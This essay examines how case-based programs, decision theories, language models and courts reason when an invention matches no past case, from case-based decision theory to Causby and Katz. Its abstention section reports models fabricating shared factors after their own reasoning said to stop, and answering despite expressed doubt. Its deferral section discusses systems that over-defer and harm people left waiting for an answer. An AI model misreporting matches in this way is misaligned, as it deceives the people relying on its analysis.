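A method can be right to leave a question open, but a robot with a child waiting in front of it still has to act. One way to reach a decision is to replace the ranking of reasons with numerical weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), which cites Canavotto and Horty's proposal, describes a framework that estimates these weights from decided cases. The framework was at least 95 per cent accurate under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80 per cent accurate when the training cases made up only a small share of all possible cases. It also handled inconsistent data.

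These are good results for unfamiliar combinations of familiar reasons, like the one the camera drone presented to the residents' committee. They are less relevant when a reason is itself new. If no training case includes the reason "no person reads it", the cases contain no evidence about its weight, and any number the system uses for it must come from somewhere else.

A simpler solution is to use a default. A program could find for the defendant unless a precedent requires a verdict for the plaintiff, or the reverse. In the trade-secrets example, both programs would follow the two precedents consistently, but they would reach opposite verdicts on 40 of the 64 combinations. In moral matters, the corresponding defaults are to permit whatever no past case forbids and to forbid whatever no past case permits. For inventions, the choice between these defaults may matter more than anything in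 the case base, and the past cases give no basis for making it.

### Case-based decision theory

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler also use a default, but a numerical one. The reason model concerns verdicts, whereas their case-based decision theory concerns results. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) suggested that people facing uncertainty decide at least partly by how well each available act has turned out in similar situations. A case in their theory consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. The value of an act in a new problem p is the sum, over all the remembered cases in which somebody chose that act, of similarity times utility:

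U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

Here s(p, q) is the similarity between the new problem and the old one, and u(r) measures how good or bad the result was. Zero is the aspiration level, a result that leaves the decision-maker neither pleased nor disappointed. An act that nobody has tried has no cases to add up, so its value is also zero.

Suppose a hospital must choose between an old drug and a new implant for a patient with a rare illness. Doctors have used the drug in two similar cases. One went well, with a utility of +4 and a similarity of 0.5 to the present case. The other went badly, with a utility of −2 and a similarity of 0.25. The drug therefore scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1.5. If the first case had instead had a utility of −4, the drug would score −2 − 0.5 = −2.5.

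| Past results of the drug | Drug | Untried implant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −2 | 1.5 | 0 | Drug |
| −4 and −2 | −2.5 | 0 | Implant |
| No similar case | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The implant scores zero in every row, whether it would cure the patient or kill him. It ranks below the drug when the drug has done well and above it when the drug has done badly, so nothing about the implant affects the choice. In the bottom row, every act, including doing nothing, has the same score, so the theory gives no guidance.

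Whether the drug counts as a success also depends on what the hospital hopes for. If its doctors raise their aspiration level by 3, the results of +4 and −2 become +1 and −5. The drug then scores 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, and the hospital should try the implant, even though nobody has learned anything new about either treatment.

Because the formula adds results instead of averaging them, an established practice can also outscore an alternative by having more past cases. Ten results of +0.5, each with a similarity of 0.5, add up to 2.5, while a single result of +4 with the same similarity scores 2. When harm accumulates in the way that worried Jonas, as with pollution from factories along a river, each apparently harmless licence would raise the score of the next.

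Following the theory therefore means being cautious about inventions when the old methods work and reckless when they fail. This is a fairly believable description of people, since desperate patients do accept treatments they would otherwise refuse. It is poor advice, though, because an unsatisfactory drug may be a good reason to look for something else but is no evidence that the first alternative is safe.

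Gilboa and Schmeidler recognize that a decision-maker who follows the formula can look naive. In *Case Based Optimization*, they argue that this shortsightedness may disappear when the same choice comes up repeatedly, because certain rules for adjusting the aspiration level make the choices optimal in the long run. This helps a shopper who can try every brand of tea, but a hospital deciding about its first implant can't wait for the long run, and the patient can't repeat the choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that when the surroundings keep changing, what people learn from an experiment may be obsolete before they can use it.

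### Comparing new acts with old ones

Gilboa and Schmeidler were also unhappy about giving every new act a score of zero. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), they describe a woman choosing between houses, one of which is in a neighbourhood where she used to own a different house. She has never lived in this one, so the original theory gives it a score of zero, the same as a house in a part of town she has never seen. Yet her earlier experience would obviously influence her choice.

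Their repair is to compare acts as well as problems. The sum now runs over all remembered cases, including those in which somebody did something else:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) · u(r)

In this formula, b is the act someone chose in the old problem q. Similarity is now a relation between problem-act pairs. This matters because an act's character can depend on its surroundings. In their example, a driver who keeps to the left in New York may be doing much the same thing as one who keeps to the right in London.

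The hospital can now learn something about the implant from an older implant. Suppose that one ended with a result of −6, and that using the new implant on this patient has a similarity of 0.5 to using the old implant on that one. The new implant scores −3. If the drug scores −2.5, as in the second row of the table, the hospital should stay with the drug, whereas under the original formula it would have tried the implant. (For simplicity, the experience with implants has no bearing on the drug here, and the reverse.)

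But a surgeon might point out that the new implant also resembles a pacemaker that worked very well, with a result of +8 and a similarity of 0.25. This adds 2 points and raises the implant's score to −1, so the hospital should try it after all. The answer depends on which old devices people think of and how similar to the implant they judge each one to be. Casuists face the same problem when they choose a paradigm.

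The theory takes these judgements from the decision-maker. Gilboa and Schmeidler ask how somebody would rank the available acts if the same past cases had ended differently. They prove that if the rankings are consistent in certain ways, they reveal the person's similarity judgements, apart from the choice of scale. For instance, if the doctors would be keener on the new implant had the old one done well, they must regard the two as similar. Imagining such changes could help a committee discover which past case is behind its opinion of an invention.

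The method shows what the doctors treat as similar, but not whether they are right. If two implants look alike but work quite differently, the doctors may rate them as very similar, and the formula will reproduce the mistake. One consistency condition is also open to question. It requires that if two possible sets of past results each favour the same act, their sum must favour it too. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this sensible in some cases but decline to call it a "canon of rationality", since there are reasonable exceptions.

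An act that resembles nothing in memory still gets a score of zero. Comparing acts makes this less common, which helps with a new implant or a new model of car, but not with the kind of invention that people say has no counterpart.

### Adding theories to the cases

When past cases run out, people usually fall back on some general idea of how things work. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, built a model that includes both. A theory in their sense is anything that assigns probabilities to the possible results of an act. The support for the prediction that act a will lead to result r is

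W(r) = σ(r) + Σ ν(t) · t(r)

The first term, σ(r), is the total similarity between the present problem and the past cases in which a led to r. In the second term, t(r) is the probability of r under theory t, and ν(t) is the decision-maker's confidence in that theory. Dividing the support for each result by the total support for all results gives the probability of each result.

If a problem is so new that no past case resembles it, the first term is zero and the decision depends entirely on the theories. A surprising event shifts weight towards the cases, because after each event the decision-maker multiplies each theory's weight by the probability it assigned to that event. Suppose two theories have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and similar cases have a weight of 0.1, so the theories together count for ten times as much as the cases. If an event then occurs to which the theories had assigned probabilities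 of 1 and 2 per cent respectively, their new weights, without rescaling, add up to 0.014. The cases still have a weight of 0.1, so they now count for about seven times as much as the theories.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which closed the New York Stock Exchange. The day before it reopened, a market analyst predicted that the Dow Jones index would fall by seven per cent, based on how it had moved after Pearl Harbor and similar attacks. He was about right. They admit that this may have been because other analysts were thinking of the same cases, so that their shared expectations helped cause the fall.

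An invention may resemble no past case and also behave as no theory predicted. The model will still yield probabilities, based on whichever theories were least wrong. Converting the support into percentages can then produce a confident-looking figure from theories that have all just failed.

Gilboa and colleagues, however, expect people to have some cases to draw on even when they consider an invention. They think most people asked about the implications of autonomous cars would look to earlier technological innovations. In another of their examples, a team of entrepreneurs asks for money to develop a cancer treatment. John finds their calculations convincing. Sarah can't fault the calculations either, but she is sceptical because she has met many convincing entrepreneurs and seen only a fraction of their projects succeed.

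Sarah has found a counterpart for the treatment without knowing any medicine. Every invention resembles earlier ones in being something new that its makers believe in. These earlier cases help people judge whether a device will work as promised or cost more than expected. They help much less in deciding who is to blame when a driverless car hits someone. The model isn't meant for that question, since it concerns what will happen, not what people ought to do. An ethics committee could use it to estimate the effects of allowing a device, but would still need to judge how much those effects matter.

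### Discovering a new possibility

The formulas so far assume that people can list the possible results in advance, but an invention often produces one that nobody listed. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, people who rule out a possibility scale up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, people who discover a new possibility scale down the old probabilities and keep their ratios the same. Suppose a hospital gives a 60 per cent chance that an implant will cure a patient and a 40 per cent chance that it will do nothing. It then discovers that the implant might change his personality. If it gives this a probability of 10 per cent, the other two fall to 54 and 36, and if it gives it 50 per cent, they fall to 30 and 20. Both answers keep the ratio of three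 to two, so the rule allows either. Keeping the ratio may also be a mistake, because the discovery could change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. If the implant changes the personalities mainly of patients whom it would otherwise simply have cured, the chance of a simple cure should fall further than the chance of no effect. Since the rule sets neither the probability of a personality change nor its seriousness, the doctors would have to judge both. Their records of earlier implants may not help, because the people who wrote them weren't looking for such changes.

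## Whether a system can tell that no case fits, and what it should do then

A program that decides by looking up the most similar past case may not detect when no case fits. Its search always returns something because one stored case is always the closest, however distant it is, just as one person in any room must be the tallest even if nobody there is tall. By contrast, hospital staff who discover an unexpected effect of an implant at least know that their old records left something out.

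A residents' committee, for example, might keep its rulings on neighbours' security cameras and describe each camera by its viewing range. It has ruled on cameras with ranges of 10, 12, 14, 40 and 43 metres. When someone complains about a camera with a range of 25 metres, the search returns the ruling on the 14-metre camera and displays it exactly as it would a perfect match.

### Thresholds and gaps

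The simplest remedy is a similarity threshold, where the program uses a stored case only if it is close enough and otherwise reports that it found no match. If the committee sets the limit at 5 metres, the 25-metre camera has no match. But somebody has to choose the limit. With a limit of 12 metres, the program would still apply the ruling on the 14-metre camera to the 25-metre one, and with a limit of 1 metre it would find no precedent for a 16-metre camera.

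Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, used such a threshold to estimate which problems a whole case base can solve. The coverage set of a case contains the problems it can solve, and the reachability set of a problem contains the cases that can solve it. Nobody can list all future problems, so Smyth and McKenna let the stored cases stand in for them. For a case base C, the definitions become

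Coverage(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c solves c′}

Reachability(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ solves c}

With a limit of 5 metres, each of the rulings on the 10-, 12- and 14-metre cameras can be used to decide the other two, and the two rulings on long-range cameras can be used to decide each other. Smyth and McKenna call such clusters competence groups. No ruling in either group covers a camera with a range between 19 and 35 metres, so the committee has a gap there. In *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, Schack (2023) mentions later work in which McKenna and Smyth looked for such gaps and proposed new cases to fill them.

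Now a neighbour installs a camera with a range of 12 metres that can also read the pulse of anyone who walks past, from slight changes in skin colour. The committee's form has no place to record this ability, so the camera's description is identical to that of the old 12-metre one and passes any threshold, however strict. Its reachability set contains three rulings, which makes it one of the best-covered problems in the records. The reason model had the same problem with unrecorded factors.

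### Searching for doubtful problems

Mülâyim and Arcos (2010), in *Predicting Dubiosity in CBR Systems*, tried to find a program's weak spots before its users did. Their method invents possible future problems by combining the recorded features in new ways, and looks for those that the program would answer with low confidence. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes them and makes small random changes. Each candidate gets the score

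confidence² × similarity factor

where a lower score is better. The similarity factor favours problems that are fairly near a stored case but not too near, and that differ from the doubtful problems already found. A further search then explores the neighbourhood of each doubtful problem.

They tried this on records of 100 animals in seven classes, with 16 features such as hair, feathers, fins and number of legs. Depending on the settings, the initial search found between 6 and 29 animals that the program would classify with little confidence, and the further search brought the total to between 108 and 243.

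The method is good at finding unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, such as the camera drone that flew overhead and looked over fences, but it can't add a new feature to the sixteen it was given. Mülâyim and Arcos made it avoid problems far from every stored case because they considered them irrelevant, although these are the problems most likely to lack a counterpart. They also excluded impossible animals, such as one with both hair and feathers. A European zoologist in 1790 might well have excluded animals that lay eggs and produce milk, and the search would then never have considered the platypus.

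### Acquiring cases before anyone needs them

*Towards Addressing Problem-Distribution Drift with Case Discovery* (Leake and Schack, 2023) proposed a more active remedy, predictive case discovery. The program tries to predict upcoming problems and get solutions to some of them in advance from an outside source, such as an expert. In the version tested, the program sorts its cases into clusters, picks a cluster at random, takes the case at its centre, changes one feature and requests a solution to the resulting problem.

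In the test Schack describes, each of the ten runs used a different random network of 100 places, ten of which travellers visited often. Each run included 1,000 journeys between one of these ten and some other place. For each journey, the program retrieved the most similar route it knew. The penalty was the number of links needed to connect the ends of the old route to the ends of the new one. One version of the program requested an extra route at every step, chosen by the clustering method with eight clusters. Another requested routes between random places, and a third requested none.

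When travellers kept the same habits throughout, the clustering method had the lowest costs and random requests came next. In another scenario, ten different places became popular after 500 journeys, and costs rose more steeply with the clustering method than with random requests because most of the routes it had collected served the previously popular places. They began to fall again about 100 journeys later, as the program collected routes to the newly popular ones. When two sets of popular places alternated, the return of the original set caused less trouble than its replacement had, since the program still had the old routes. In the last scenario, routes expired after 100 journeys. Costs fell at first and then climbed, because the program ignored a route's age and kept retrieving expired ones. Schack concludes that no strategy is best for every kind of change.

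An invention is usually more like the abrupt change than like steady habits, so the test gives a committee some reason to spend time on questions unlike its usual ones. Predictive discovery could also help soon after an invention appears. For example, as soon as the first complaint about a pulse-reading camera arrives, the committee could ask for opinions on several variations of that complaint.

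Requesting new examples helps much less with inventions that nobody has imagined. Even the program's random requests were for journeys between places already on the map, so it could not ask for a route to a town that nobody had built. Someone also has to be able to solve the requested problem. A route planner can do that for any two places, but there may be no expert on the ethics of a device that does not exist.

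### When a program can recognise the unfamiliar

Machine learning researchers have studied a more general form of this difficulty. They call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the examples a program learned from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked when a program that has seen only familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They proved that this is impossible in general, even if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

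Suppose each situation is a point on a map, and a program has seen a thousand familiar ones. A new point between two of them may be a new example of a familiar kind, or it may belong to a new kind that occupies the spaces between the familiar ones. Infinitely many ways of dividing the map into kinds fit the thousand points, and the program has no basis for choosing among them.

Further assumptions make detection possible. One is that every new situation lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The program can then accept any situation within τ of an example it has seen and reject the rest. It will never mistake a new situation for a familiar one, because no new situation can be that close, and it will reject fewer familiar ones by mistake as it sees more examples. Detection is also possible if new and familiar situations don't overlap and the probability of at least one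 kind changes smoothly across the map. Under either assumption, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough, unless the familiar situations all fit within an area of known size.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work reasonably well because real data often have such convenient properties. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) likewise proved several impossibility theorems but noted that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. So the theory doesn't rule out useful detectors. But a committee that relies on a similarity threshold assumes that new situations will be far from old ones, and the pulse-reading camera violates that assumption because it is at distance zero from an old one.

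A program that learns its own features can also fail to notice that no past case fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors check only whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from somewhere new. If the learned features do not separate new inputs from old ones, the detector will miss the new ones. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* gives an example from 2023 in which detectors trained on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds performed poorly on pictures that belonged to neither class but shared incidental features with the training pictures.

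Estimating how often new kinds of case will turn up is easier than recognising one. The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of past examples that were the only one of their kind as the chance that the next example will be of a new kind. If 10 of a committee's 200 complaints were each the only one of their kind, the next complaint has roughly a 5 per cent chance of being of a new kind. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai and colleagues, uses this estimate to show that language models must get some rare facts wrong. But the estimate depends on examples continuing to come from the same source, so it will be too low in the year that shops start selling pulse-reading cameras.

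### Whether language models stop when they should

Language models have a clear advantage here because they do not need a form with fixed boxes. A model that reads a full description of the new camera can point out the pulse readings. But noticing a difference is useful only if the model then stops treating the old ruling as a match.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested something close to this. They gave eight language models a trade-secrets dispute and two precedents, each described by a list of factors. The models had to argue for the plaintiff using one precedent, respond for the defendant using the other, and then reply for the plaintiff. In 30 of the problems, the dispute shared no factors with either precedent, and the models had instructions to say so and stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 and Alibaba's QwQ in 17, but three models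 never stopped.

This should have been easy, since the models only had to compare short lists. One of them, a version of DeepSeek's R1, wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, and then claimed to have found some. The precedents in the models' spurious arguments had nothing to do with the dispute, but most of the factors cited were in the case materials, so a reader who checked only the facts could easily have missed the error.

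Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found similar failures on a much larger scale. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, including moral dilemmas and questions with missing information. In one, a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog and mentions the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than the models they came from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can to some extent recognise internally whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to say that it isn't. If so, part of the remedy may be to get models to act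 on that recognition.

More capable models still did poorly at deciding when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and explained the scoring to them. Under the two strictest rules, a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right answer gained, and abstaining scored zero. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero under both rules, worse than if they had never answered.

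The models scored better when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, this check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It is less promising for false matches, because if a model mistakes the new camera for an old one both times, its answers will agree and it won't abstain.

A high rate of abstention can also mislead, because a system may be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than to the confidence they require. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on a rule that told them to answer only if they were more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the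 required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent made almost no difference to the rate.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and most of their questions were about facts rather than what to do. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, and finds that their responses are a reliable guide to how they handle real but rare ones. A similar test with imaginary inventions could show whether newer models recognise when no past case fits.

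### A rule for deferring

Suppose a system does suspect that its cases don't fit. A natural view is that it acts well by deferring, and a short calculation shows when this is right. Let p be the system's confidence that its answer is correct, E the cost of an error and D the cost of deferring. If the system decides, its expected cost is (1 − p)E. It should therefore defer when

(1 − p) · E > D

which is the same as p < 1 − D/E. If an error costs 20 and deferring costs 1, the system should decide only when it is more than 95 per cent confident. At 90 per cent, deciding has an expected cost of 2, twice the cost of deferring. Moon traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

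Kalai and colleagues express the same idea as a score. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses L, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds L/(1 + L). In the example, a right decision is 1 point better than deferring and a wrong one is 19 points worse, so L is 19 and the threshold is again 19/20, or 95 per cent.

The rule needs a small change when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the loss is 20 for wrongly permitting the pulse-reading camera, 4 for wrongly forbidding it, and still 1 for deferring. Let q be the chance that the committee ought to forbid the camera. Permitting it then has an expected loss of 20q, and forbidding it 4(1 − q). The committee should permit the camera if q is below 5 per cent, forbid it if q is above 75 per cent, and defer in between, so it needs to be much more confident to permit the camera than to forbid it.

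### Confidence from the wrong cases

The calculation is sound, but it depends on p, and a system usually learns how confident to be from old cases. If a program was right in 97 of the last 100 cases in which it was 97 per cent confident, that is good evidence about the next ordinary camera, but not about the pulse-reading camera. The rule fails in the cases where the committee most needs it, because the program will be very confident about a new camera that looks identical to one on record, and will follow the rule and decide.

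Moon found a milder version of this problem. He set up an external rule that let a model's answer through only if the model's confidence, corrected against known answers, was above a threshold. When he corrected the confidence using one collection of trivia questions and applied the rule to another, the rule did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than letting the model answer "I abstain". Both collections contained short factual questions, so they differed far less than an invention may differ from everything before it.

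A committee could reduce this risk with a cruder trigger that ignores confidence. For example, it could have a person review every complaint about a device that went on sale after the committee's latest ruling. The committee would need to know only when the device went on sale, not what was new about it. The reviewer would waste time on many ordinary cameras, but would also see the one that reads pulses.

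### What deferral costs

The camera is either on or off while the committee waits, so even deferring requires an interim decision. Suppose the owner installed it to watch over her father, who has a weak heart. If each week of waiting does 1 unit of harm and an answer takes ten weeks, D rises to 10, and the committee should decide at any confidence above 50 per cent. Systems that treat deferral as harmless will defer too much, and most of the harm will fall on the people waiting for an answer.

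The rule also assumes that whoever receives the question will answer it correctly. If that person has a chance e of being wrong, deferring costs D + eE, and the system should defer only when

(1 − p) − e > D/E

With the original losses of 20 for an error and 1 for a referral, the system should refer a question only if the other person's chance of error is more than 5 percentage points lower than its own. An expert on a new device may not be that much more accurate, because the expert has no precedent for it either. If a nurse refers a question to a doctor, the doctor refers it to an ethics committee, and the committee refers it to a national body, the answer may come from people who know less about the patient than the nurse does and no more about the device.

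Still, the person who is asked may be able to gather information the system lacks by visiting the house, asking the neighbours what worries them and finding out what happens to the readings. Deferral is most useful when it leads to this kind of inquiry, rather than to a decision based on the same incomplete form.

### Reversible acts, divided questions and imagined cases

Instead of deferring, a committee can look for a decision that is easy to correct. It might allow the camera for a month, on condition that the owner deletes the pulse readings every evening. If this reduces the harm of an error from 20 to 4, the committee needs to be only 75 per cent confident instead of 95. But people also judge from experience whether an act is reversible, and an invention can make that judgement unreliable too. A neighbour can take down her camera, but if she has already learned from it that the man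 next door has an irregular heartbeat, nobody can make her forget it. Harm that accumulates slowly, as in Jonas's examples, may look reversible until it is too late.

Another possibility is to split the situation into parts that do have precedents. The new camera films people who walk past, which the committee has allowed at a range of 12 metres. It also takes a medical measurement without consent, which a doctor may not do. Splitting the case this way gives the committee a relevant rule that its search for similar cameras missed. But one precedent supports allowing the camera and the other supports forbidding it, and even when all the parts are acceptable, the whole may not be, as with the triple contract.

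The committee could also imagine cases and decide them before anyone brings a real one. Schack tested a computer version in which a program makes "ghost cases" by adapting stored ones. He left a group of similar cases out of a collection of house records to create a large gap. The program then chose which cases to keep as the collection shrank. When it could also choose ghost cases up to three adaptations away from a real one, its relative competence, a measure of how many test problems it could solve, was as much as 27 percentage points higher. In a wider comparison, adding ghost cases helped on four of the five data sets.

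These results are encouraging for filling a gap between known cases. But Schack notes that ghost cases tend to appear close to existing ones and may help little in regions far from them. Their solutions also depend on the rules for adapting old solutions. Nobody has a comparable rule for turning a verdict on filming into a verdict on reading pulses, so a person would have to judge each imagined case. Those judgements are still useful. If the committee members object to a camera that reads pulses but not to one that counts passers-by, they have learned that bodily information matters to them, and they can add a box for it to the form.

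### When the first decision becomes the precedent

A committee that has to act on an invention can make its best guess and correct it later. But in a case-based system, once the committee stores that guess as its ruling on the pulse-reading camera, with a new box on the form, the ruling becomes the closest match for every similar camera that follows. Later members may find ten consistent rulings and take them for ten independent judgements, although the committee copied nine of them from the first.

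Smyth and McKenna's competence model can make this worse, because a case that no other case covers forms a new competence group and adds a full point to the estimated competence of the case base. The committee's five original rulings form two groups and score 2. A ruling on the 25-metre camera would raise the score to 3, whether the ruling was wise or foolish. A program looking for gaps would then treat this one as filled and search elsewhere.

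The deferral rule can take this into account. If the committee would repeat an error in ten cases, the error counts as 200 instead of 20, and the required confidence rises from 95 to 99.5 per cent. Hardly anyone can be that sure about an invention, so a committee that followed the rule literally would defer almost every first decision. But if it always defers and nobody sends back an answer, its records will remain empty and the tenth complaint will be as hard to decide as the first.

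Deciding provisionally is a better option, provided the records show that the decision was provisional. The committee could store its ruling with an expiry date, the reason for it and a list of what the members did not know, and instruct the program not to count it as a precedent until someone has reviewed it. The harm from an error would then be closer to 20 than to 200. Carrying out the review takes some discipline, because by the expiry date several neighbours may have bought cameras in reliance on the ruling, and the members who doubted it may have left. Someone also has to find out how the camera has affected people who walk past the house, since they may never learn that it read their pulse and so may never complain.

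## How courts, medicine and religious law have dealt with inventions

Courts, doctors and rabbis have been ruling on new inventions for well over a century, and some of their first rulings stood for decades before anyone overturned them. Gábriš (2019), in *Systematic versus Casuistic Approach to Law*, argues that when technology creates a situation that no rule covers, lawyers should reason case by case until legislators or scholars supply a rule. In practice, case-by-case reasoning and rule-making have overlapped, and legislators have sometimes acted decades before the courts found a workable analogy.

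### Aircraft and the ownership of the sky

An old maxim of English law gave the owner of land everything above it, up to the heavens. Courts had long given landowners a remedy against neighbours' buildings that overhung their land, and a New York court had given one against a telephone wire that crossed a plaintiff's land without touching it. If courts had applied the maxim to aircraft, every flight would have been a trespass against thousands of owners.

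In 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, Congress dealt with most of the conflict between air travel and the maxim that landowners own the air above their land. The Air Commerce Act gave the public a right to fly above a minimum safe altitude set by regulators. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Act superseded the maxim, but the law on air travel remained unclear. It was especially unclear below the minimum altitude, where every aircraft must fly to land.

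The Causby family raised chickens near an airport in North Carolina. From 1942, military aircraft passed 83 feet above their property as they came in to land, 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and the family gave up the business. They claimed that the government had in effect taken their property and owed them compensation under the Constitution.

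In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court began by considering the maxim that whoever owns land also owns the air above it. The maxim fitted aircraft very well, but the justices rejected it in a few lines because they could not accept that anyone who flew across the country would be exposed to countless lawsuits.

The government also argued that its planes had never touched the land. The Court instead compared the flights to an elevated railway. If the government built one over the farm at the height of the planes, it would be taking part of the Causbys' property, even if none of the supports stood on their land. The Court concluded that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can use in connection with the land. Flights take his property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with his use of the land.

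Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, also used a railway as his comparison, but he imagined it next to the farm, while the majority had imagined it overhead. He wrote that nobody would seriously claim that a noisy elevated train takes possession of the houses next to it. He also quoted a lower-court judge who had pointed out that the first railways terrified cattle and that a farmer's chickens have to get used to the tractor.

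The comparison with a railway overhead has a weakness, because planes passing just outside the boundary would also have caused the noise and glare that ruined the chicken business. If compensation depends on planes flying over the land, a neighbour who suffers equally from planes passing beside his farm gets nothing. Courts later disagreed about such cases. In 1962 a federal appeals court, in *Batten v. United States*, refused compensation to homeowners whose land the planes did not cross, while Oregon's supreme court, in *Thornburg v. Port of Portland*, held that such owners could have a claim.

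The Supreme Court decided *Causby* 20 years after the Act and 43 years after the first flight. Even then, it declined to say exactly how high a landowner's air extends, and drones now fly in airspace whose ownership it left undecided. Black thought the whole matter belonged to Congress, because courts lacked the staff and methods to work out rules for air travel.

### From sealed letters to telephone calls

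Roy Olmstead ran a Seattle business that smuggled alcohol during Prohibition and took orders by telephone. Federal officers tapped the lines for months from the streets and from the basement of an office building, without entering any of the smugglers' homes or offices. The smugglers argued that the wiretaps violated the Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures.

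The most promising precedent for requiring a warrant to tap a telephone was an 1878 ruling that officials need one to open a sealed letter in the post. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this analogy by five votes to four in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the Fourth Amendment mentions papers, which include letters, and that the government runs the post and forbids anyone to open other people's mail, but did not protect telephone calls in the same way. He added that the officers had only listened, and that someone who installs a telephone intends to project his voice outside the house.

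Justice Louis Brandeis replied that a private call is essentially the same as a sealed letter. He thought tapping a telephone was, if anything, worse than opening a letter, because it exposes everyone who calls that number or receives a call from it.

Both sides cited the same precedent but disagreed about which of its features mattered. One can test Taft's reasons by imagining a private company that carries sealed letters. If the police would still need a warrant to open them, the government's role in the post is irrelevant, and only the difference between paper and sound remains. Taft could have relied on that difference, since the Amendment's wording supports it, but Brandeis thought the Amendment's purpose mattered more.

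Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes focused instead on the fact that wiretapping was a crime in the state of Washington. He saw no body of precedents that bound the Court on whether the government could use evidence its officers had obtained by committing a crime. The Court therefore had to choose between catching criminals and keeping the government from committing crimes itself, and he thought it the lesser evil to let some criminals escape. Judges rarely admit so openly that precedent doesn't settle a question. Taft thought precedent did settle this one, because an old common-law rule allowed evidence however the police had obtained it.

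Taft had also written that Congress could protect telephone calls. It passed a law against wiretapping in 1934, according to Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis*. But the ruling remained a precedent for other devices. In 1942 the Court followed it in *Goldman v. United States*, where agents had listened through an office wall with a sensitive microphone. They had not trespassed to use it, so by the reasoning of the earlier ruling there was no search.

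In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the rule that a Fourth Amendment search requires physical trespass. FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth and heard Charles Katz passing on betting information. His lawyers argued that a booth is a protected area, and the government argued that it isn't. The Court declined to decide that question, because the Amendment "protects people, not places". It reasoned that a person who shuts the door of the booth and pays for a call is entitled to assume that nobody is broadcasting his words to the world.

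The Court took 39 years to change its rule. Brandeis had already supplied the best comparison in 1928, so the change did not come from a new one. The Court said that its later decisions had eroded the old rule. In 1961, for example, it had ruled that the Fourth Amendment covers spoken words as well as objects. The telephone had also changed from a fairly recent invention into something nearly everybody relied on, and the Court mentioned the "vital role" public telephones had come to play. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity.

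The agents in *Katz* had relied on the earlier rulings and had taken care to record only Katz's side of his calls. They had acted reasonably, given what they could have known. The Court reversed the conviction anyway, because the agents had not obtained a warrant.

### Phone location records

The rule in *Katz* protects whatever privacy society is prepared to recognise as reasonable, so courts must still decide what is reasonable when a new device appears. Mobile phones create a record of where they have been because they connect to nearby radio masts several times a minute. In 2011, police investigating a series of robberies obtained such records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The phone companies supplied 12,898 location points covering 127 days.

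The government's precedents were a 1976 case about bank records and a 1979 case about the numbers a man had dialled from his home. In both, the Court had ruled that people who voluntarily give information to a company can't expect it to stay private from the police. Carpenter's side could point to rulings on tracking. In 1983 the Court had allowed the police to follow a car using a radio beeper, but had left open whether it would allow round-the-clock surveillance. In 2012 five justices thought that tracking a car by satellite for 28 days invaded its driver's privacy.

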